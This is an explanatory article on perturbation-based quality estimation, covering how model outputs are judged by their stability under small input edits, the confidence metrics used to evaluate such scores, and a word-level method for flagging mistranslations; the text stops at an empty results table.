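# Perturbation-based quality estimation: judging a model's output by how much it changes when the input is slightly edited

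## What the method does, and how confidence scores are judged

Perturbation-based quality estimation is a way to judge a single output of a machine learning model without knowing the right answer. It makes small changes, called perturbations, to the model's input, runs the model again on each changed version, and measures how much the output changes. A smaller change suggests a more trustworthy output. The name comes from machine translation, where Dinh and Niehues (2023), in *Perturbation-based QE*, used the idea to identify wrong words in translated sentences. Researchers also apply it to language models, speech recognition and images.

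In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" Jay-Z is older, so the answer is yes, but GPT-3 answered no with a probability of 92%. They then reworded the question four times. GPT-3 answered yes when asked whether it was *likely* that Jay-Z would turn 60 first, and when Kendrick Lamar was moved to the front of the sentence. It answered no when "hit" replaced "reach", and when the question used "is it possible". A confidence score is any number attached to an output that is meant to be higher when the output is more likely to be correct. Here, the score is the share of new answers that match the original, which is 2/4, or 0.50. GPT-3 gave each of its five answers a probability of at least 83%, so those probabilities alone did not reveal the inconsistency.

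### The procedure

Methods of this kind differ a good deal in detail, but they share five steps.

1. Make the edits: produce several slightly altered copies of the input, by hand, by rule or with the help of another model.
2. Run the model on the original and on every copy.
3. Match the outputs, which means deciding which of them count as the same. For yes and no this is trivial. For two translations of a sentence, a program has to line up the words; for two paragraphs, a further model usually has to compare the meanings.
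4. Combine the differences into one score.
5. Apply a threshold. Outputs above it go through, and the rest go to a person or a stronger model, or the system declines to answer.

The Jay-Z rewordings are meaning-preserving edits, so the correct answer should stay the same. Translation methods can also use meaning-changing edits, which should change only a known part of the output. For example, replacing "John" with another name in an English sentence should change only the name in the German translation. Any other word that changes may be mistranslated.

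The score in step 4 depends on how the answers are compared. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, gave the model Qwen3-8B seven versions of a multiple-choice maths problem, including a reordered one, one laid out as a dialogue and one in Chinese. The model chose E twice and A three times, and twice it gave no answer that their program could read. They scored agreement as the share of all pairs of answers that agree. Seven answers make 21 pairs, of which four agree (one pair of Es and three pairs of As), so the score is 4/21, or 0.19. The rule from the Jay-Z example, which compares each new answer with the original one, would give 2/7, or 0.29, because the original answer was E, which the model chose twice. Both scores are low although E was correct, so a low score is a reason to check an answer but does not prove it wrong.

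Everything here rests on one assumption: an output with solid grounds behind it survives small edits, and a shaky one often doesn't. Dinh and Niehues have a reason for believing this about translation. A system that is unsure, they argue, falls back on accidental correlations from its training data, so that its choice of a word comes to depend on parts of the sentence that ought not to matter. For language models there is some direct evidence. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), researchers took questions in French that six models had answered correctly and sorted them by the gap in probability between each model's top two candidate answers. In all six models, the quarter with the narrowest gaps flipped to a wrong answer most often after editing. So flips do cluster where the model was nearly undecided. (The finding also suggests that the probabilities, where a user can get them,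 already hold part of the same information at no extra cost.)

The assumption can fail in both directions, though. *perturber* (2026), which describes a software service for producing such edits, includes cases where a doubled space alone turned a right answer into a wrong one. In the other direction, GPT-3 might well have answered no to all five versions of the Jay-Z question. Comparing outputs cannot reveal a consistent error like this, where the wrong output stays the same under every edit.

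### Why estimate quality without a reference

Developers normally test a translation system by comparing its output with references, which are translations that people have written or approved. In everyday use, there is no reference for a translation or a chatbot's answer. Quality estimation is the task of predicting an output's quality without a reference.

References take time and money to produce, and even formal evaluations now run short of them. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) explain in *In the Blind* that ten language pairs in the main translation task of WMT26, the 2026 Conference on Machine Translation, had no human references. To create substitutes, they had seven models translate 3,277 documents and used trained quality estimators to help choose the best version of each. In the first round, 154 of the chosen documents appeared to be in the wrong language, mostly fluent Russian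 or Ukrainian where the task called for Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian. Favouring candidates that agreed with one another still left 87 such documents, because several candidates could share the same wrong language. References are still useful where they exist. Lavie et al. (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* that standard metrics using a reference beat large language models at scoring individual segments.

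The strongest quality estimators for translation are trained on examples that people have labelled good or bad. Dinh and Niehues object that such labels are expensive and that an estimator trained on them detects only the kinds of error found in the labelled examples. Perturbation avoids both problems because it needs no training. It also needs only black-box access, which means a user can apply it by sending inputs and reading outputs, without seeing probabilities or anything else inside the model.

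### Three other sources of a confidence score

Token probabilities are the cheapest alternative. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and gives each a probability. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, write the confidence in a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ as the product

$$C(x,s)=\prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i},x),$$

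where each factor is the probability of one token given the question and the tokens before it. Ten tokens at 95% each give 60%, and twenty give 36%, so a long answer looks doubtful merely for being long. Researchers therefore often correct for length. The score needs no model call beyond the one that produced the answer, but it does need access to the probabilities, and many commercial models offer only text. It also mixes up doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" compete for the same probability.

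Repeated sampling runs the same input several times with random decoding, so the model can pick different tokens each time. When Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one that differs by a single letter (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). Their score, semantic entropy, first appeared in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). It groups sampled answers that mean the same, putting two answers together if each implies the other, and measures how spread out the groups are. With a share $p_k$ of the answers in group $k$, the entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. Ten answers that all agree give 0, a split of seven, two and one gives 0.80, and ten different answers give 2.30. For short answers, Farquhar and colleagues draw ten samples per question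 and compare meanings with a language model or a smaller classifier. The original formula weights the groups by token probabilities, but a version that counts answers works about as well and needs only black-box access.

Stated confidence is a percentage, or a phrase such as "very sure", that the model writes when asked how confident it is. This method needs only text access. It takes no extra call if the request is sent with the question, and one if it is sent after the answer. In some versions the model lists several candidate answers and divides its confidence among them, which makes it less likely to put all of it on one. The main weakness, according to Wang and Zhang (2026) in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, is that the stated confidence may reflect a style of talking the model learned in training rather than how likely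 it is to be right.

By comparison, the Jay-Z example took six calls: one to ask the original question, one to have another model write four rewordings, and four to ask the rewordings.

### Judging the scores

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Discrimination is the ability to rank correct outputs above wrong ones. Calibration means that scores match the actual rate of correct outputs, so about 80% of the outputs with a score of 0.8 are correct. Six invented answers illustrate how much the two can differ. Score A might come directly from a method, score B changes A's values but keeps their order, and score C gives every answer the model's overall accuracy.

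| Answer | Correct? | Score A | Score B | Score C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | yes | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 3 | no | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 4 | yes | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | no | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 6 | no | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | | 89% | 89% | 50% |
| ECE (two groups) | | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Brier score | | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Three correct and three wrong answers make nine pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Score A ranks the correct answer higher in every pair except the one where answer 3 outranks answer 4, so its AUROC is 8/9, or 89%. Ties count as half, so score C gets 50%, the same as guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so A and B have the same AUROC.

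Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, with outputs grouped by confidence. Here there are two groups, split at 0.5. Score A ranks answers well but is badly calibrated. Its values all fall in the upper group and average 0.93, but only half the answers are correct, so its ECE is 0.43. Score C has an ECE of exactly zero but is useless for choosing between answers, a problem that Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. ECE also depends on the grouping. With ten groups instead of two, score B's ECE rises from 0.08 to 0.28, because each answer is then in its own group. In practice ECE needs hundreds of outputs, and even then the average can hide poor calibration within a group. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, the answers that Qwen3-14B gave with a confidence between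 0.4 and 0.5 had a mean confidence of about 46% on both original and edited questions. Their accuracy was 51% on the original questions and 34% on heavily edited ones, though the overall ECE hardly changed.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower values are better. It rewards both calibration and discrimination. Score B beats C because it separates correct answers from wrong ones, and C beats A because A is so overconfident. The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means the expected penalty is smallest when the reported confidence equals the true probability of being correct. For an answer with a 70% chance of being correct, the expected penalty for reporting $q$ is $0.7(1-q)^2+0.3q^2$, which is smallest at $q=0.7$. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and Huang, 2026)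 used the Brier score to grade the stated confidence of 15 leading models, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

Some tasks call for a plain verdict, good or bad, and then the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the common choice. With "good" as the positive label, let $TP$ and $TN$ be the numbers of correctly labelled good and bad outputs, $FP$ the bad ones labelled good and $FN$ the good ones labelled bad. Then

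$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{TP\cdot TN-FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

which runs from -1 to 1. A threshold of 0.92 on score A labels answers 1 to 4 good and the other two bad, for an MCC of 0.71. A threshold of 0.5 labels all six good, and the MCC is by convention 0. This is what makes the measure useful when one label is rare. If 95 of 100 translated words are right, a program that approves everything is 95% accurate and still gets an MCC of 0. The organisers of WMT26 (2026) chose MCC for this reason in a new task, in which entrants have to say whether a translated passage is free of errors.

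Ranking is the more natural test for perturbation scores. Four rewordings can produce only five different values, and the 0.50 for Jay-Z is a share of matching answers, which need not equal the chance of being correct. Such scores are still good enough for choosing the most doubtful tenth of outputs to send to a reviewer. Reading a score as a probability requires rescaling it first, as from A to B. The rescaling has to be fitted on outputs whose correctness is known, so the method then needs labels.

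### Practices that look similar

Robustness testing uses the same edits and reruns, but it evaluates the model rather than individual answers. The tester has the correct answers and measures how fragile the model is across a whole set of questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased questions for 13 models and found that up to 23% of the questions changed between right and wrong, while overall accuracy typically moved by no more than five percentage points because losses and gains largely cancelled out. These results are useful for choosing a model, but they don't show which of its future answers to doubt.

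Input attribution aims to find which parts of an input shaped the output. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, sample many outputs with and without an edit and test statistically whether the edit made a difference beyond the model's ordinary randomness. A large effect may be appropriate, for example when the edit changes the meaning of the question, so estimating quality from attribution also requires a rule for which effects are suspicious. Dinh and Niehues record which source words influence each translated word, and their rule is to distrust a translated word that too many source words influence.

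Developers also use edited inputs in training, as data augmentation or as part of the training objective, to change the model itself. *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reports one such attempt. The edits were large enough that human readers' scores fell from 91.2 on intact text to 10.8 after the researchers shuffled the words.

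Finally, researchers use edits to test confidence scores and quality estimators. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) changes irrelevant details of a prompt and checks that the confidence score stays the same. *Pushing the Right Buttons* (Kanojia, Fomicheva and colleagues, 2021) edits the finished translation instead of the input, to see whether a quality estimator detects the change. In one example, deleting "not" from a sentence saying that a man "had not intended" to offend Buddhism lowered the estimator's score only from 0.83 to 0.82, whereas swapping the punctuation marks in another sentence lowered it from 0.81 to 0.69.

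## Choosing the edits and checking that they are small

An edit is informative only if the person making it knows how it should affect the correct output. An edit that preserves meaning should leave the output unchanged, so any change counts against the output. When an edit changes the meaning, replacing one word in the input may correctly change several words in the output. For example, if "The cat is asleep" becomes "The dog is asleep" before translation into German, a good system changes both the noun and its article, because *die Katze* is feminine and *der Hund* is masculine. If the word for "asleep" also changes, that word is suspect.

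*Inv-Entropy* (2025) gives a geometrical argument for using edits that preserve meaning. Let $f^*$ be the function that gives the correct answer to any input, and $\hat f$ the model that approximates it. Nobody can compute $f^*$, but it should take the same value on paraphrases because they share an answer. Paraphrases therefore lie on a contour line of $f^*$. If $\hat f$ varies along that line, its slopes differ from those of $f^*$, and this can be detected without knowing the correct answer. The test misses consistent errors, where the model is wrong by the same amount all along the line. The argument also fails if an edit changes the meaning enough to leave the contour, so a good deal of work goes into preventing this.

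### The text edits in use

The most familiar edit is a paraphrase, usually written by a language model. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, paraphrased maths problems this way. Pedapati, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Confidence Estimation via Black-Box Access*, preferred back-translation, from English into French and back, because a language model asked to paraphrase a long passage tended to omit parts of it. *Rowen* (2024) leaves the question in the second language and compares the answers across languages. A model may have learned less in the second language or may process it less accurately, and disagreement is then weak evidence about the first answer.

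The table has one example of each main kind, some of them invented. Only the last row is a meaning-changing edit.

| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | How many peaches does Steven have? | How many peaches is Steven in possession of? |
| Back-translation | He turned down the offer. | He refused the offer. |
| Reordering of premises | Ann is taller than Bo. Bo is taller than Cy. Who is tallest? | Bo is taller than Cy. Ann is taller than Bo. Who is tallest? |
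| Filler characters | Is a tomato a fruit? | Is a tomato a fruit??? |
| System message | You are a helpful assistant | You are a friendly assistant |
| Layout | a numbered list | the same items with dashes |
| Notation | 1000 | 1,000 |
| Translation | What is the capital of France? | Quelle est la capitale de la France ? |
| Masked word | The cat is asleep. | The dog is asleep. |

The system message is a standing instruction that a chat model receives before the user's question. Gao and colleagues replaced it with one that meant nearly the same thing or left it empty, and in other runs they added line breaks, tabs or extra punctuation to the question. For the last row, a program hides one word and a language model proposes others that fit the gap. Dinh and Niehues edit sentences for translation this way. With speech and images, the usual edit is to add a little random noise.

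Some edits that look harmless to a person can change a model's output a lot. *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2024) found that performance could fall by more than 30% when the premises of a problem were put in an awkward order. *Lost in Reordering* (2026) rearranged groups of words in maths questions written in Hindi, which has fairly free word order. Accuracy fell from 66% to 63% for Qwen3-30B but from 57% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B. At least 55% of Llama's correct answers must therefore have become wrong, and a confidence score based on this edit would treat those correct answers as doubtful. Paraphrasing seems to have less effect. In *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026), ordinary paraphrases hardly changed a model's estimates, but presenting the same evidence in a different order did.

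The effect also depends on the model. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, edited six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the largest drop in accuracy for each kind of edit. Padding the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 21.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. Paraphrasing lowered it by about a point or less for most models, although GPT-5, running with minimal reasoning, lost 5.7. Romanou and colleagues suggest caution about the paraphrasing results, because a language model that writes the paraphrase may standardise the wording and so make the question easier. Such an edit would be too mild to expose an unreliable answer.

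### Measuring the strength of an edit

If an edit is too weak to change any answers, every output gets the same score and AUROC stays at 50%. An edit that is too strong changes the question, so even a perfect model gives a different answer. The effects of multiple edits also build up. Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added typos, and that some pairs of edits together lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by up to about 45% on one benchmark.

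The simplest measure of an edit's strength is word overlap. Faghih and colleagues divide the number of words two questions share by the length of the shorter one, and discard any paraphrase that scores 0.8 or more because it barely differs from the original. A second measure, embedding similarity, converts each text into a list of numbers and scores how similar the lists are, up to a maximum of 1. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the reworded prompts averaged 0.93, well above the 0.80 that researchers often treat as high similarity.

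These measures show how alike two texts are, which isn't the same as whether the answer survives. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, illustrate the difference. Calling bacon a vegetable is a large change in meaning, but it has no bearing on what happens to bacon on a hot stove. Conversely, if a student stirs 25 grams of salt into 500 grams of water instead of 1,000, a single number has changed, and the mass of the mixture drops from 1,025 grams to 525. They therefore rate strength by its effect on the reasoning behind the original answer:

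| Strength | Effect of the edit |
|---|---|
| 0 | The meaning stays the same, or the change does not touch the reasoning |
| 1 | A minor shift that leaves the support for each option in place |
| 2 | Support for an option clearly weakens, disappears or reverses, but no other listed option gains it |
| 3 | Support clearly moves to another listed option |

The saltwater edit rates 2, because 525 grams was not among the options. Le and colleagues compared three automatic measures with a person's ratings of edited questions. The correlation with the human ratings was -0.10 for embedding distance, 0.07 for the change in how predictable the text was to a small language model, and 0.89 for ratings by the language model Gemini 3 Flash. The comparison was not quite even, since Gemini also received the original reasoning, the rating scale and worked examples. *perturber* reports a better result for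 embeddings, a rank correlation of 0.57 with a language model's verdicts on whether the meaning stayed the same. Its edits ranged from extra spaces to complete rewrites, though, and embeddings can probably separate those more easily than they can detect one changed number.

### How often answers flip at each strength

With strength on a scale, it becomes possible to ask how often edits of each strength change the answer. Le and colleagues define the flip rate at strength $s$ as

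$$FR(s)=\frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{s_i=s \text{ and } y_i\neq y_i'\}}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}\{s_i=s\}},$$

where $s_i$ is the strength of edit $i$, and $y_i$ and $y_i'$ are the model's answers before and after it. The denominator counts the edits of that strength, and the numerator counts those that changed the answer. Ideally $FR(0)$ is close to zero and $FR(3)$ is high.

In one study, GPT-4o mini rewrote 230 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets, adding at least one mistake to each question. Gemini rated the strength of the edits. Four small models, with roughly three to eight billion parameters, then answered both versions. The option with the highest probability counted as the answer, so random decoding did not affect the results.

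Stronger edits generally flipped more answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Llama-3-8B changed its answer after 84% of the strength-3 edits and about 15.5% of the strength-0 edits. This 68.5-point gap was the widest for edits to the question, though some gaps were wider for edits to the models' written reasoning. The narrowest gap for edits to the question was 12.6 points, for Llama-3.2-3B on questions about sport. Le and colleagues suspect that this model may have memorised some of the questions during training. Across the datasets, $FR(0)$ was often above 20%.

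A method that relies on meaning-preserving edits uses the bottom of this scale, where Llama-3-8B changed about one answer in six. Strength-3 edits changed about five in six. A model that understands the question should change its answer after such an edit, so including one by mistake is most likely to make sound answers look unreliable. However, all the edits began as deliberate mistakes, so even those at strength 0 are not clean paraphrases. The flip rate also does not account for whether the first answer was right, so it does not measure how well flips identify errors.

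### A paraphrase that changes the question

A variant of one of Tanneru and colleagues' problems shows how a bad paraphrase affects a score. The original question is "Jake has 17 peaches, 11 fewer than Steven. How many does Steven have?", and the answer is 28. A sound paraphrase would be "Steven owns 11 more peaches than Jake, who owns 17. How many does Steven own?" Suppose the paraphrasing model also produces "Jake has 17 peaches, and Steven has 11 fewer. How many does Steven have?", to which the correct answer is 6.

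A model that makes no mistakes would answer 28 to the original question and to three sound rewordings, and 6 to the faulty one. Three of the four new answers match the original answer, so the score is 0.75. With a threshold of 0.8, the correct original answer would go to a reviewer.

Gao and colleagues try to limit such damage by giving less weight to rewordings that look less like the original. If word overlap supplied the weights here, this would make the score less accurate. The faulty version shares 12 of the original's 13 words, an overlap of 0.92, while the sound one shares only 10, or 0.77. If all three sound rewordings have that overlap, the weighted score is 30/42, or 0.71, which is lower than the unweighted score. Gao and colleagues use other similarity measures, but any measure that rewards shared wording could cause the same problem. The faulty version can also hide an error.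 A model that wrongly subtracts in the original problem answers 6 to both, and this agreement makes its wrong answer look reliable.

### Checking that the meaning survived

Romanou and colleagues treat an edit as valid if the correct answer stays the same and the text still contains everything a reader needs to find it. This suits quality estimation, where a change of tone does no harm. Not every published edit passes this test. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) counts adding hedges such as "roughly" as an equivalent rewrite, but "write roughly 100 words" allows texts that "write 100 words" forbids.

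Researchers usually check the edits with a language model, called a judge. Faghih and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-mini whether the original and edited questions asked for the same thing, then had a smaller model test whether each question implied the other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict on 92.4% of grade-school maths questions and 98.0% of questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

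A score draws on several paraphrases at once, so it is more likely to include a faulty one than those percentages suggest. If 7.6% of the maths paraphrases are faulty and the faults fall at random, a set of eight has a 47% chance of containing at least one. Requiring a second judge to agree raised the share of sound maths paraphrases to about 97.7%, which would lower that chance to 17%. The stricter check also reduced the average number of paraphrases left per question from 8.4 to 7.3 with GPT-5 as the second judge, and to 4.4 with GPT-5.4-mini.

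Faghih and colleagues' overall findings held under the stricter check, but the results for some strong models changed a lot. The share of maths questions on which GPT-4.1-mini's original answer differed from its majority answer fell from 2.7% to 1.4% when GPT-5 was the second judge. For the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, it stayed near 18%. Bad paraphrases may well account for much of a strong model's apparent inconsistency, because it has so little real inconsistency.

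The test should check that the original text implies the edited text and that the edited text implies the original. Pedapati and colleagues report that the original text implied more than 99% of their edited texts, but a text also implies any shortened version of itself. In one of their examples, the paraphrase of a passage about the Normans omits the sentence on how the Normans' descendants merged with the Carolingian cultures of West France. A one-way test would accept this paraphrase, even though it lacks the evidence needed to answer a question about the Carolingians.

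Using different models for writing and judging also makes sense, since a model that misreads a phrase when it paraphrases may misread it again when it judges. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for both in their main check. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini judged them, and a further test checked whether the original and the rewording implied each other. Careful instructions to the writing model are not enough. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) told it to preserve every number, name and requirement, but the meaning still changed occasionally.

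Judges can also accept unclear rewrites. *SPARTA* (2025) found that they often accepted ones so long or abstract that they resembled riddles. It therefore kept only rewrites that received the judge's top score and discarded any whose meaning was far from the original's.

Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 judge 2,400 of their riskiest edits, which were typos, deleted small words, and merged or split words. Three experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5 agreed with them 94% of the time. GPT-5 found only five edits that lost crucial information, and these followed a pattern. For instance, they split a phrase such as "greater than" or deleted "of" or "to" from a statement about quantities. A rule that protects such words, along with numbers and negations, would be a simple safeguard.

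### The *perturber* catalogue

Two studies of "typos" may have used different kinds of typos. *perturber*, a service and software library from IBM Research, is meant to give researchers common definitions. It has 68 edits in 11 families, which cover words, characters, layout, notation, padding, added framing such as a persona, paraphrase, the order of reasoning, the structure of data formats, hidden instructions for security tests, and an unchanged control. Each call applies one edit. Edits that follow fixed rules always give the same result for the same text, settings and random seed. Edits that need a language model can vary, and some have adjustable strength. For example, back-translation drifts further from the original when it passes through a more distant language.

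The service comes with a preview of a larger study, which measured the average change in accuracy on 1,172 ARC-Challenge questions. The edits changed the questions but not the answer options.

| Edit | Example | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic typos | Whaft best describeSS skin? | -2.30 |
| Repeated characters | Which isss aaaa renewable resource? | -1.88 |
| Confusable words | "off" in place of "of" | -0.85 |
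| Doubled spaces | two spaces between some words | -0.34 |

These averages do not reliably show how often a confidence score will react. The 0.85-point drop for confusable words is a net loss of about ten questions, but around fifty answers changed on each model, because the edit corrected some answers and made others wrong.

*perturber* uses Llama-3.3-70B to judge whether each edit preserves the meaning. It judged the meaning to be the same in every pair for edits to layout, notation and padding, in 74% of pairs for edits to words, and in 15% for edits that change the content on purpose. The service also records how many characters each edit changed, since a judge's approval of nearly identical texts proves little. These rates come from only six input texts, and the judge made at least one plain mistake, when it marked "What is the capital of France" as equivalent to an edited question beginning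 "Why did the capital of France". A model that correctly answered the first with a city and the second with a reason would look inconsistent.

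## Replacing source words one at a time in machine translation

Researchers first edited source sentences to make translation systems fail, and only later to grade translations. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) showed that adding one token to the source sentence, chosen by a simple search, could make many common designs of translation system hallucinate, or produce a translation with no connection to the source.

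### The token-insertion test

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used a simplified version of the search.

1. Translate a sentence and compare the result with a reference translation. Skip the sentence if the two have too little in common.
2. Put a common token at the start of the source sentence and translate again. Repeat this with 30 different tokens.
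3. Record a collapse whenever the new translation has almost nothing in common with the first one.

Both comparisons use an adjusted form of BLEU, a score for how many words and phrases two texts share. The adjusted form counts only single words and pairs of words, as *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) explains. The first translation must score above 0.09 against the reference, and a collapsed translation scores below 0.01 against the first. Step 1 needs a reference, so the method tests robustness and cannot estimate quality in everyday use.

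The results of Raunak and colleagues suggest that the sentences that collapse did not have worse translations to begin with, so collapse may not be useful for quality estimation. They trained ten small German-to-English models on random subsets of 160,000 sentence pairs. To measure how far a pair had been memorised, they compared the models that had trained on it with the models that had not. Of the 100 most memorised sentences, 51 collapsed after at least one of the 30 insertions, compared with one of 100 sentences drawn at random from the rest. The gap shrinks to 8 against 4 when only an exact match with the reference counts as success in measuring memorisation. A model usually translates a memorised sentence well, so many of these fragile translations were probably good. The collapse showed that the model had recalled a translation, which is a different fault from translating incorrectly.

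Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, tested the link with quality more directly. They translated from English into 31 languages with ChatGPT and four dedicated translation models, and edited the source by misspelling words, changing capital letters or inserting a common token. Collapses correlated only very weakly with the quality of the original translation. However, the researchers had first discarded sentences that any of the models translated badly, then kept the best-translated fifth of the remainder, so they could not test whether bad translations collapse more often.

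Collapses were also rare. For languages with plenty of training data, ChatGPT and three other models had none, and the average rate stayed below 0.3% for every model even where data was scarce. Most of ChatGPT's collapses disappeared when Guerreiro and colleagues sampled another translation, so chance may have contributed as much as the edit. Further training can also reduce collapses. *An Empirical Study of Translation Hypothesis Ensembling with Large Language Models* (2023) reports fewer in Alpaca, a version of the language model LLaMA trained to follow instructions, than in LLaMA itself.

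The number of collapses also depends on the kind of edit. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) reports that, in English-to-Chinese translation, inserting a token produced 1,307 collapses, misspelling produced 623, and capitalising words produced 270.

Hallucinations also occur without any edit, and these are the ones users encounter. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, annotated more than 3,400 translations and found that earlier detectors were largely inadequate. The probability the system assigned to its own translation worked best. A usable edit-based score needed to detect changes much smaller than the collapse of a whole translation, and to locate them within the sentence.

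### Labelling each translated word

Dinh and Niehues examine which source words a translated word depends on. For example, when "My friend has a Ph.D. degree, and now she is a professor" is translated into German, "friend" becomes *Freundin*, the feminine form. This choice should depend on "friend", which supplies the meaning, and "she", which supplies the gender. If *Freundin* also changes when another word replaces "degree", that is a sign that the translation of "friend" is unreliable.

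The method has five steps:

1. Hide one source word and have a masked language model, which predicts missing words from their context, propose $n$ replacements. Do this for each source word in turn.
2. Translate all the edited sentences.
3. Align each new translation with the original one, word by word. The Levenshtein method finds the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The Tercom method also lets blocks of words move.
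4. For each source word, label every word of the original translation as consistent, a direct outcome or inconsistent.
5. For each translated word, count the source words that make it inconsistent. If there are more than $t$, label it bad.

Two thresholds decide the labels in step 4. For source word $i$ and translated word $j$, let $a_{ij}$ be the share of the $n$ new translations in which word $j$ stays the same, and let $u_{ij}$ be the number of different versions of word $j$ divided by $n$. The word is consistent if $a_{ij}>c$. It is a direct outcome if $u_{ij}>p$, because a word that changes with nearly every replacement is presumably the translation of the replaced word. Everything in between is inconsistent, and source word $i$ then counts as an influence on it. The number of influences on word $j$ is

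$$I_j=\#\{\,i : a_{ij}\le c \ \text{ and }\ u_{ij}\le p\,\},$$

and the word is bad if $I_j>t$.

In one example, the source sentence is "John met his wife in the hot spring of 1988." The system translated it as *John traf seine Frau in der heißen Quelle von 1988.* *Quelle* means a spring of water, but the year suggests that the sentence is about the season, *Frühjahr*. The table shows what happens when each of four other words replaces "John".

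| Replacement | John | traf seine Frau | in | der | heißen | Quelle | von 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | Er | same | im | (empty) | same | Frühjahr | same |
| Sam | Sam | same | im | (empty) | same | Frühjahr | same |
| James | James | same | same | same | same | same | same |
| David | David | same | same | same | same | same | same |
| Share unchanged | 0/4 | 4/4 | 2/4 | 2/4 | 4/4 | 2/4 | 4/4 |
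| Different versions | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Label | direct outcome | consistent | inconsistent | inconsistent | consistent | inconsistent | consistent |

The husband's name should not affect whether "spring" means water or a season, but replacing "John" with "Sam" produces the season, while replacing it with "James" produces the water. "John" therefore counts as an influence on *Quelle*, as well as on *in* and *der*, which also change. Replacing "met" affects the same three words, but replacing "his" or "wife" affects none. Four source words influence *Quelle*, so the method labels it bad. No source word counts as an influence on *John* or *traf*, so the method labels them good.

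### The tuned settings

Dinh and Niehues tried many combinations of settings on sentences whose words were already labeled good or bad. For English to German, the best combination was $n=30$, $c=0.95$, $p=0.9$ and $t=2$. It replaced only content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and pronouns), took the replacements from the masked language model RoBERTa and used Tercom for the alignment.

With 30 replacements, these thresholds are strict. A word is consistent only if it stays the same in at least 29 of the 30 translations, so two stray changes create an influence. A direct outcome needs at least 28 different versions. If several replacements for "met" are near-synonyms that share a German translation, there may be only 20 different versions, and the rule as written then counts "met" as an influence on its own translation. Setting $t$ at 2 means that a word is bad only if it has at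 least three influences, which allows for some of this noise and for legitimate influences such as "she" on *Freundin*.

The best settings for Chinese were $p=0.8$ and $t=4$, with every token replaced, including punctuation. The higher limit probably worked better because replacing more tokens gives each translated word more chances to change.

The price of all this is the number of translations. The sentence about John has six content words, so it needs 180 extra ones.

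### Accuracy on ordinary translations

Dinh and Niehues tested the method on data from the 2021 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT21). Every translated word in the data is labeled good or bad. They tuned the settings on English–German and English–Chinese, then used the German settings for Czech and the Chinese settings for Japanese.

The method was compared with two others. The first labels a word good if the translation system gave it a probability above 0.45 for German or 0.60 for Chinese. The second is the conference organisers' supervised baseline, a model trained on human labels for seven language pairs, including English–German and English–Chinese but none with Japanese or Czech. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients (MCC).

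| Method | German | Chinese | Japanese | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
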